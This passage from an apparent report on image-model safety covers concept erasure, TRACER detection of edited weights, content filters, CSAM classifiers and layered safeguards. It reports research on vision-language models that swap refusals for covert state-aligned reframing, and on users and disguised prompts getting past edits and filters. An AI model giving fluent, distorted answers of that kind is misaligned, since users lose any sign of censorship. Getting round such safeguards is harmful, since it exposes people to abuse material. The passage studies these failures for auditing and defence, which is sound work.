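Several research teams have warned that their own editing methods could be misused. Chatthee and colleagues write that somebody could erase concepts associated with particular demographic groups or religious identities. Xiahou and colleagues mention that users could suppress "benign or protected attributes" and disable safety mechanisms, which could include a model's labelling of its pictures. *GEM* (2026), which presents an erasure method for flow-matching models, warns of ideological censorship and the removal of cultural or political content.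 Like the warnings about amplification, these describe possible misuse, not observed cases.

### From refusal to reframing

The best measurements of a move from open refusal to hidden distortion come from *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The study covered vision-language models, which describe images rather than generate them, and did not involve concept erasure.

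Researchers gave nine open-weights models, seven of them Chinese, a set of 200 pictures on politically sensitive subjects and ran further tests on some of the same subjects. They collected 21,708 responses in total, half to Chinese prompts and half to English ones. Two AI judges checked every response for refusal and, separately, for state-aligned framing, meaning it advanced the government's official account, for example by calling a detention facility a vocational training centre or a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square a military parade.

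Four of the models are successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen series:

| Model | Refused | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Counting only refusals would suggest that censorship had roughly halved. A keyword search for refusals found 73 percent of them but only 4.6 percent of the reframed answers. A fluent wrong answer gives the user no reason to check it. Yang and colleagues call a refusal an honest signal because it shows what the system won't discuss.

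The study covers only four models from one company, and they differ in size and, in the last case, architecture. It can't show that regulation or a deliberate decision caused the change. It is also hard to judge whether an answer advances an official account, and the three human experts who checked a sample agreed on this much less than on refusals. The main AI judge missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts identified, but about 86 percent of the cases it reported were correct. The true rates are therefore probably higher than those in the table.

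Across all nine models, the same weights produced state-aligned framing in 16 percent of responses to Chinese prompts and 6 percent of responses to English ones. An auditor of an image generator should likewise test prompts in languages besides English and count misleading pictures separately from refusals.

This may even be directly relevant to image generation, because FLUX 3 Image Klein and the Krea 2 models encode prompts with versions of Qwen3-VL. State-aligned framing was also far more common when a sensitive subject was named in words (36.5 percent) than when it was shown in a picture (9.8 percent), so the distortion seems to come mainly from the language side. But an image generator uses the encoder's internal numbers, not its written answers, and Yang and colleagues tested a larger version than the one in Klein. It is not yet known whether the distortion affects the pictures, but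 this would be fairly easy to test.

### TRACER: finding the erased concepts in the weights

Someone who suspects a hidden edit could generate pictures of thousands of things with both the original and edited models and compare them. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACER, a much faster method that needs no pictures.

Removed concepts can be detected because an edit such as UCE changes the output most for inputs that overlap with the erased embeddings. The weight change therefore contains some information about the erase list.

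TRACER reads that trace in six steps:

1. It subtracts the original weights from the edited ones, $\Delta W = W' - W$, and keeps every matrix in which the change is larger than rounding error.
2. It uses a few probe words to find out what kind of input each changed matrix receives. Matrices that receive the text encoding form one group. Any matrix that receives something else, such as a mixture of text and image features, stays on its own.
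3. For each matrix it calculates $M = \Delta W^T\Delta W$, which records how strongly the change responds to each input direction. It rebalances these results so that heavily edited layers don't hide the others, then adds them up within each group. The sum, $G$, is the footprint of the edit.
4. It encodes every word on a long list as the changed matrices would receive it, averaging over phrases such as "a photo of a church". It can also reduce the components that most words share, since these would make some words match almost any footprint.
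5. It picks the word that explains most of the footprint, then the word that explains most of what is left, and so on. It skips words that overlap with one already chosen, such as a longer phrase containing it.
6. It looks for the point at which the leading word stops standing out from the rest. The number of words chosen by then is its estimate of how many concepts the editor erased.

The share of the footprint that a set of words $S$ explains is

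$$\phi(S) = \frac{\text{tr}(P_S\,G\,P_S)}{\text{tr}(G)}$$

where $P_S$ projects onto the space that the words' embeddings span, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal.

In the two-dimensional example, where UCE redirected "lighthouse" to "building" and preserved "windmill", the weight change and its footprint are

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}-1 & 0.75\\ 1 & -0.75\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta W^T\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}2 & -1.5\\ -1.5 & 1.125\end{pmatrix}$$

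Without rebalancing, "lighthouse" explains 64 percent of this footprint, "building" 36 percent, "bell tower" 8 percent and "windmill" none. (The shares total more than 100 percent because the embeddings overlap.) TRACER would correctly identify "lighthouse". "Building" comes second because it was the edit's anchor and was unprotected, so the edit disturbed it too.

Reversing the sign of $\Delta W$ leaves $\Delta W^T\Delta W$ unchanged, so an edit that strengthens "lighthouse" can have exactly the same footprint as one that suppresses it. Deng and colleagues tested only erasure. In principle, TRACER should also detect amplified and redirected words, but an auditor would have to generate pictures to find out how those words were edited.

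#### How well it works

Deng and colleagues counted a result as correct only if TRACER named every erased concept and nothing else. For objects, they tested twelve erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with up to 20 objects erased at once, and a few methods on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. TRACER recovered the exact set in at least 94 percent of the edited models in every setting, and in all of them in most settings. For artists' styles, the lowest figure was 92 percent, for ESD with ten erased styles. TRACER also identified every concept erased with the robust methods AdvUnlearn, STEREO or Meta-Unlearning.

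These percentages may be less exact than they look. For ESD with five erased objects, the paper reports 94 percent in its main results but 100 percent in a later test of TRACER's components, and it doesn't explain the difference. Either figure would still be very good.

The researchers also compared TRACER with an image-based search, which generated images of each of 1,000 candidates with both models and ranked the candidates by how much less recognisable they had become. Both methods received the true number of erased objects. The table shows the share of erased objects that the image search found, averaged over 50 edited models per setting. SPEED and ScaPre are newer closed-form methods.

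| Erasure method | 1 object erased | 3 objects erased | 5 objects erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 82.0% | 33.3% | 16.2% |
| UCE | 92.0% | 68.7% | 36.6% |
| SPEED | 76.0% | 60.0% | 38.8% |
| ScaPre | 90.0% | 78.7% | 52.0% |

TRACER found 100 percent in all twelve settings. The image search probably does worse because erasure also damages similar concepts, so a wine glass can look as much like a target as a cup does. TRACER avoids some of this confusion by updating its ranking after each choice. Without those updates, its result for ESD with five objects fell from 100 to 56.4 percent.

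TRACER took seconds and was at least 150 times as fast as the alternatives on image models. This speed makes it practical to search tens of thousands of words, although the standard list in the object tests had only 1,000.

#### When it works

TRACER needs the original weights, so an outsider can use it when somebody edits a public model such as Stable Diffusion and shares the result. If a company suppresses concepts before it first releases a model, outsiders have no original weights to subtract. If the model is available only through a hosted service, they have neither the original weights nor the edited ones.

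The word list must also contain the target. Deng and colleagues describe an extension that builds phrases of up to three words, but they report no success rates for it. The extension uses only words that the text encoder handles as a single token, which rules out many surnames. An auditor looking for political censorship should therefore supply the names of politicians, protests and massacres, in every language the model understands.

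Finally, TRACER detects only censorship done by editing the model's weights. It can't detect a prompt filter, an adjustment during sampling or a subject that the developer left out of the training data. The tests also left out models that had been changed in other ways. If someone has fine-tuned the model on other pictures as well, the weight change will include both effects, and it is unknown how well TRACER would separate them.

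### Censorship exposed, or privacy lost

A researcher could use TRACER to check whether the publisher of an edited model has quietly removed a protest movement. Someone else could use it to identify people whose faces the publisher removed for privacy. The original model may be able to draw thousands of people, but a list of the removed faces would single out the few who asked for protection. Deng and colleagues raise this concern.

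They haven't shown that it works for faces, which they left out of the tests because the erasure methods they tried also damaged other content. The results for artists make the risk plausible, since those targets are also people's names. A famous person would be easiest to find, because the name will be on any list of celebrities. Finding a private individual would require a list that includes that person, such as a company's staff or a school's pupils.

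Withholding the original model may not always solve the problem. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) studies models that have unlearned a whole class of data and infers the removed class from the altered model alone. It is unclear whether this would work for image generators, which have no fixed list of classes. Giving auditors both versions can also reduce the privacy of people who never asked for their data to be removed. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) finds that somebody who can compare a model before and after unlearning can learn more about which data remained in its training set.

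### Should publishers list their edits?

The main argument for publishing a list of removed concepts is that users can't otherwise tell an edit from an ordinary mistake. With a list, a teacher who gets an odd picture of a protest can check whether somebody removed the subject. Auditors could also choose better tests, because they would know which neighbouring concepts to examine. *GEM* calls for transparency about erased concepts, and the EMCID team calls for it about edited concepts in general. Similarly, Giada Pistilli, principal ethicist at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, said Baidu should explain whether it blocked words in ERNIE-ViLG because the law required it or because it thought them wrong.

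Secrecy also protects less than it seems to. If the original weights are public, determined people can run TRACER, while ordinary users remain uninformed.

The argument against publishing a list of removed concepts is strongest when the list would name people. Someone who asked to be removed after being deepfaked may not want their name in a public file, especially since the edit may be reversible. A list also saves attackers from having to search for what was removed, and it can't be recalled once people have copied it. These concerns hardly matter for a broad category such as nudity, because people already expect a publisher to suppress it.

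A dishonest publisher can leave edits off the list, but if TRACER then finds an unlisted word, the publisher has to explain the omission.

On balance, publishers should list their edits by default, except those that remove private individuals. Each entry should give the erased phrases, the anchor, the reason and the date. Any safety-relevant edit should carry a prominent warning, and companies that build apps on the model should show that warning to their users, few of whom will read the model's documentation. For private individuals, the publisher can state how many it removed and let an independent auditor check the names in confidence.

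The illustrator can decide whether the list should include her name. Before she does, the publisher should tell her that leaving her name off may not keep the removal secret if the unedited model is already public.

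## Combining edits with content filters

Companies that edit a model can also add prompt and image filters. Unlike an edit, a filter can block a request outright. The extra protection from a filter depends largely on whether it fails on the same requests as the edit.

### How a filter decides

The crudest prompt filters block any prompt that contains a forbidden word. They miss synonyms, and they block "a crew shooting a commercial" if "shooting" is on the list. According to *Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), DALL·E 3 and Google's Imagen use trained text classifiers instead. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation information for developers* (2026) describes a classifier that accepts text and pictures. The classifier returns an overall flag, a flag and a score for each category of harm, and, where relevant, the type of input that triggered each category. A developer can use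 the scores to set a stricter limit for one category than for another.

A newer kind of filter is a language model that reads the operator's written policy along with the request. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach when harms are changing quickly or training examples are scarce, and when speed matters less.

The best-known image filter is the safety checker that accompanied Stable Diffusion. It uses CLIP to turn the finished picture into an embedding $v$ and compares it with stored embeddings $c_i$ for 17 explicit concepts. If

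$$\frac{v^Tc_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert c_i\rVert} > t_i$$

for any of them, where $t_i$ is a threshold, the user gets a black image. Suppose a similar checker had to block lighthouses, with a threshold of 0.5. A picture with a similarity of 0.6 would be blocked, and one with 0.4, perhaps a lighthouse in thick fog, would pass. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would catch the foggy lighthouse but probably also some factory chimneys. The checker has no entry for anything outside its list.

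### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Companies already had hash matching, which compares an uploaded picture with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A newly generated picture usually has no fingerprint on file, so a service also needs a classifier that can detect CSAM in previously unseen pictures. OpenAI's classifier does this and gives a separate signal for whether the material may be AI-generated. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main US reporting system, helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases.

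Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) covers OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI estimated that, on pictures users had uploaded, the classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. It also reported that each flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from the first result, because having the same number of correct flags but only 52 percent as many flags in total makes each flag 1/0.52 ≈ 1.9 times as likely to be correct. Neither figure measures how many abusive images both tools missed.

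The early partner fal, which hosts generative models, reported that reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. SafetyKit, another early partner, reported that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations. These figures are not directly comparable, because fal measured how many flags were correct, while SafetyKit measured how much of one kind of material the classifier found.

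The most worrying result is a racial gap in detection. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal detected 61.3 percent of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups reported. The share of images it missed was therefore two and a half to four times as large for those tagged as Black. If the test images are representative, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

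OpenAI depends on other organisations for its data, and the racial tags follow US categories, which don't measure appearance. The field also lacks common standards for evaluating such tools. Rodriguez and colleagues note that other developers don't publish comparable cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their classifiers do better. OpenAI's disclosure makes its product look worse than those of competitors who don't disclose such problems, but an operator can use the card to decide where human review is most needed.

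OpenAI offers the classifier free through its API to organisations it has approved. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), applicants must be able to review flagged material and report it to NCMEC. A company running a hosted service may meet these conditions, but someone running a downloaded model at home won't.

### False alarms and misses

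Filters for nudity and sexual content also make more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three common "not safe for work" (NSFW) classifiers and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. They also made more mistakes on pictures of people with lighter skin and of younger people.

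These classifiers therefore raise more false alarms for light-skinned people, while OpenAI's classifier misses more images tagged as Black. Both errors could arise if filters learned from their training data to recognise exposed skin mainly when it is light, but the errors come from different systems and nobody has shown a common cause.

Content filters also raise false alarms on art. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) counted every artistic nude as harmless and tested three classifiers on two sets of images, one of contemporary censored art and one from WikiArt, an online art collection. All three wrongly flagged a significantly larger share of the censored art. This is partly to be expected, because those works had already been censored.

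Content filters also often miss sexual images in harder tests. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* reports that classifiers, including general models such as GPT-4o and Gemini, missed between 4.1 and 36 percent of synthetic nude and sexual pictures with unusual contexts.

*Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) tested prompt filters on six sets of disguised harmful prompts. To catch 95 percent of them, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety would have had to block 76 percent of harmless prompts on average. The figure was 7 percent for one set and 100 percent for two others, so the average is a poor guide to how the filter will perform on a particular kind of prompt. These results warrant some caution because the paper proposes a competing detector.

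A stricter system can refuse many more harmless requests for a small gain in safety. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), an extra layer of refusals raised the score for safe results from 0.955 to 0.971 but lowered the score for avoiding unnecessary refusals from 0.941 to 0.856. If these scores are read as shares of test prompts, unsafe results fell by 1.6 percentage points and unnecessary refusals rose by 8.5. That trade may be worthwhile for blocking child abuse material but not cartoon violence.

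### Where filters and edits differ

| | Prompt filter | Image filter | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| How someone with the files can remove it | Don't run it | Don't run it | Fine-tune the model or find an unedited copy |
| What it tends to miss | Disguised or indirect requests | Unusual pictures and content outside its categories | Indirect requests, reference images and optimised inputs |
| What happens to a wrongly affected request | Refusal before generation | Refusal after generation | A wrong or worse picture, usually without notice |
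| How fast the operator can change it | Minutes for a word list or written policy | Minutes for a threshold, longer for a new category | Seconds to hours for the edit, plus testing |

On a hosted service, where users can't remove any of the three, the practical difference is how hard it is to correct a mistake. If a prompt filter blocks "breast cancer screening", the company can add an exception as soon as someone complains. If an edit damages the model's medical pictures, the company may not notice for months, and it must then redo the edit and test its side effects again.

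An edit has an advantage over a filter when a request is mostly acceptable. Asked for a harbour with a lighthouse, a well-edited model can draw the harbour and leave out the lighthouse, while a filter can only allow or block the whole request. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) notes that edits can reduce reliance on filters, but often fail on paraphrased prompts or damage safe content.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other, so adding another may not help. Qiu and colleagues warn that SafeGen, which trains a model to put a mosaic over explicit content, may conflict with ESD because the two have different training objectives. They also argue that Safe-CLIP, an edited text encoder, can weaken methods that steer away from a concept's embedding, because the encoder no longer represents that concept properly.

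### Harmless things that are harmful together

Both filters and edits usually deal with one concept at a time. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Chaoshuo Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied harmful pictures that combine two acceptable things, such as a syringe and white powder, which together suggest drug use. (This is not the Zhang of the double-projections paper.) They collected 51 such pairs and tested ten text-to-image models with 5,851 prompts. They trained an automated judge to decide whether both things appeared and whether the picture was harmful.

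Stable Diffusion 1.4 avoided a harmful combination on 58.5 percent of the prompts, and FLUX.1 on only 1.6 percent. This is mainly because Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew both things in only 49 percent of its pictures, compared with 99 percent for FLUX.1. When both things appeared, Stable Diffusion 1.4 avoided the harmful meaning in 14.7 percent of cases and FLUX.1 in 0.9 percent. A model that follows prompts more faithfully is therefore more likely to produce harmful combinations.

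Zhang and colleagues then tried nine suppression methods on SDXL, using the ten pairs with the most prompts. The unedited model avoided the harmful combination 22.8 percent of the time. This rose to 38.6 percent with UCE, 39.9 percent with ESD and 44.6 percent with KSCU, the best method tested. Across the nine methods, the share of pictures that correctly showed unrelated pairs fell from 89 percent to between 67 and 78 percent. The researchers used default settings, and most of the methods were developed for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so tuning might improve the results.

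The basic difficulty would remain, because erasing syringes would spoil pictures of vaccinations, and erasing the phrase "drug use" might not affect a prompt that names only the two objects involved.

Filters had mixed success with the same kind of picture. Stable Diffusion's safety checker caught none of the harmful combinations, which is unsurprising given its list. Q16, a more general image filter, caught 53 percent, and a prompt filter called NSFW-T caught 83 percent. But NSFW-T also raised many false alarms. Based on the published recall, precision and accuracy, it must have flagged about 35 percent of the harmless examples, compared with about 1 percent for Q16. Its reported precision was still 96 percent because the test contained more than ten harmful examples for each harmless one.

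Training a filter on such combinations helps most with the ones it has already seen. One image filter's detection rate rose from 21 to 91 percent when the training and test pictures shared pairs, but reached only 68 percent on new pairs. New jokes and political symbols will keep creating combinations that no training set contains.

Some of the labels are debatable, though. One example labels the combination of a child and an arcade "underage gambling", although many arcades are ordinary places for children to play. When both things appeared in a FLUX.1 picture, the judge counted it as harmful 99 percent of the time. Three experts checked the prompts and pictures, and the prompts were meant to bring out the harmful meaning. Even so, the results are better evidence that models draw the requested combinations than of how much harm the pictures would do.

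### Moderator: editing by context

A more precise edit would target the combination without affecting its parts. *Moderator* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that turns rules for such edits into weight changes. One example rule removes pictures of Tom Hanks advertising McDonald's but keeps ordinary pictures of him. A rule can specify the objects, actions and styles it covers, the reason for it, and whether to remove, replace or blur the content.

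Moderator first uses the original model to generate pictures that break the rule. It then calculates a task vector from them and subtracts it from the model's weights, which makes the model worse at generating the forbidden combination. As with other task-vector edits, an edit against the advertisement could also affect other pictures of Hanks or hamburgers.

The rules came from a study of 153 problematic prompts, which Wang and colleagues sorted into 24 kinds of moderation need. They found that whether content is acceptable depends on the platform, country and context. Facebook, for instance, restricts nudity but makes exceptions for breastfeeding, health and protest.

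In one experiment with Moderator, 14 people acting as administrators needed an average of 2.29 versions of a policy to pass the tests. In another, 32 Stable Diffusion users tried to get forbidden content out of the edited models. Within 15 attempts, 65 percent of them had failed, though with so few users the true share could reasonably be anywhere from about 48 to 80 percent. The others needed 8.3 times as many attempts as before.

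This is a useful obstacle for casual users, but a third of the people still succeeded. Wang and colleagues designed Moderator for settings where users can only send prompts, and describe it as an addition to filters. An administrator also has to think of a combination before writing a rule against it. No one seems to have tested Moderator on the 51 pairs.

### The combined failure rate

The probability that forbidden content reaches the user is

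$$P(\text{shown}) = P(\text{edit fails}) \times P(\text{filter misses} \mid \text{edit fails})$$

In an invented example, an edited model still produces banned content on 10 percent of test prompts, and the image filter misses 20 percent of banned pictures. If the failures are independent, the user gets a banned picture on 2 percent of the prompts (0.10 × 0.20). If the filter instead misses 60 percent of the banned pictures that the edited model still produces, the result is 6 percent. The filter's miss rate therefore has to be measured on pictures made by the edited model, not taken from the filter's published figure.

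An edit can raise a filter's miss rate even if the filter doesn't change. For example, the original model might make 500 banned pictures from 1,000 prompts, and the filter might miss 100 of them because they look unusual. If the edit removes 400 of the 500, mostly typical ones, the filter might miss 60 of the 100 that remain. Its miss rate would rise from 20 to 60 percent, though users would receive 60 banned pictures instead of 100. Multiplying the share of banned pictures left after the edit (20 percent) by the filter's original miss rate (20 percent) would wrongly predict that users receive only 20.

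It is sometimes reasonable to assume that two safeguards fail independently. In the tests of harmful combinations, NSFW-T missed 16.9 percent and Q16 missed 47.1 percent. If their failures were independent, both would miss 8.0 percent, which is close to the 7.9 percent they missed together. This may be because NSFW-T checks the prompt and Q16 checks the image. An edit such as UCE and a prompt filter both depend on wording, so they seem more likely to miss the same indirect requests. This is a conjecture, and no published experiment seems to report the separate and joint failure rates of an edit and a filter.

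Hosted services sometimes measure their whole system. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a language model that checks requests before generation and a second model that then checks all incoming text and pictures and the final image. OpenAI tested this system with prompts designed to produce forbidden content. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the service's two image models, 77.0 percent of the prompts led to a safe picture, the system blocked 21.9 percent, and 1.09 percent gave the user a forbidden picture. The system blocked 89.1 percent of the prompts for sexual content, and 0.52 percent gave the user a forbidden picture. For prompts about criminal and other wrongdoing, 2.86 percent did.

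These rates come from an automated judge and deliberately difficult prompts, so they don't describe ordinary use. They also don't show how well the image model would behave without the checks, because the system can block a request before the model generates an image.

The joint rate for an edit is fairly simple to measure. With the filters off, the operator generates pictures with the original and edited models from the same prompts and starting noise, and has people label them. The operator then runs the filters on the saved prompts and pictures to get the failure rates for no protection, the edit alone, the filters alone, and both together.

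### What an edit changes for the filter

When an edit reduces the number of banned pictures a model makes, a larger share of the content filter's flags can be wrong. Suppose a service makes 10,000 pictures, 500 of them banned, and its filter catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags 400 banned pictures and 95 harmless ones, so 81 percent of its flags are correct. If an edit cuts the banned pictures to 100 and the filter's error rates stay the same, it flags 80 banned pictures and 99 harmless ones, so only 45 percent of its flags are correct. Human reviewers then have fewer cases overall but spend a larger share of their time on harmless ones. They may be tempted to raise the filter's threshold, which would let more of the remaining banned pictures through.

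Those remaining pictures may also be harder to recognise, though this is less certain. The EMMA benchmark offers some indirect evidence. CLIP, which Stable Diffusion's safety checker also uses, produced labels that matched human labels much less on edited models' pictures. But EMMA tested object recognition, so a nudity filter may not show the same drop.

Filters could also misjudge replacement pictures, flagging a harmless one or missing a partly erased nude. According to *UnsafeBench* (2024), widely used image filters such as Q16 were trained on real-world pictures. Their training may not have included the half-finished bodies or mosaics that an edit can produce. Direct experiments on this also seem to be lacking, but an operator could easily run one on the pictures saved for the joint test.

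A successful edit can also hide attempts to make forbidden content, because the image filter has nothing to flag if the model draws a meadow instead. OpenAI's *Moderation* suggests using filter results to send requests for review or act against accounts, as well as to block content. ChatGPT's new warnings, which pause an account for 24 hours, also depend on detecting the attempt. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* reports that users still try to make abuse material even though OpenAI's models are trained to refuse.

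A service with an edited model therefore needs to check and record the original prompt before any rewriting. Alternatively, it could use Qiu and colleagues' method, which scores each part of the prompt for possible harm and then removes the harmful meaning from the text embedding. The operator could record those scores and still give the user a harmless picture.

### For a hosted service

A company that controls its model and filters can start with the measures that are easiest to correct:

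1. Write down what the service forbids, including exceptions for medicine, art and news, and decide which mistakes matter most in each category.
2. Check uploaded pictures. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* lists hash matching for known abuse images and classifiers for new ones.
3. Filter prompts and keep a record of blocked attempts, with strict limits on who can read it.
4. Filter every finished picture, and have trained people review serious or uncertain cases.
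5. Edit the weights where the filters remain weak.
6. Measure the whole system on forbidden and harmless requests, and repeat the test whenever a part changes.

If the company trains its own model, it should also keep the most dangerous material out of the training data. The edit comes late in this list because its side effects are harder to notice and correct. The illustrator's style is an exception, and an edit may be worth making immediately, because a prompt filter can block her name but a standard image filter is unlikely to recognise her style.

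### For an open-weights release

When users receive the model's files, the training data come first instead, because a filter that users can leave out offers little protection against anyone determined. Data filtering is also incomplete. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, by Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, examines a proposal to keep pictures of children out of a model's training data so that the model can't combine them with sexual content. It finds that current detectors can't remove all children from a dataset. Even a perfect filter would remove ordinary family pictures and school scenes.

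The publisher should next edit the weights to suppress what remains. Before release, it should then fine-tune copies of the model on harmless pictures and repeat the tests. The download should include prompt and image filters that are on by default. These will protect people who run the model as supplied, including businesses that want to avoid accidental nudity, and a licence can require companies to keep them.

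The publisher can't recall the files once they are released, so it needs to decide in advance what result would stop the release. If someone with a few pictures and a consumer graphics card can restore the illustrator's style, releasing the model may still be reasonable, since that person could probably teach the style to another open model. If the same effort restores the ability to make child abuse images, the publisher should keep the model on its own servers.
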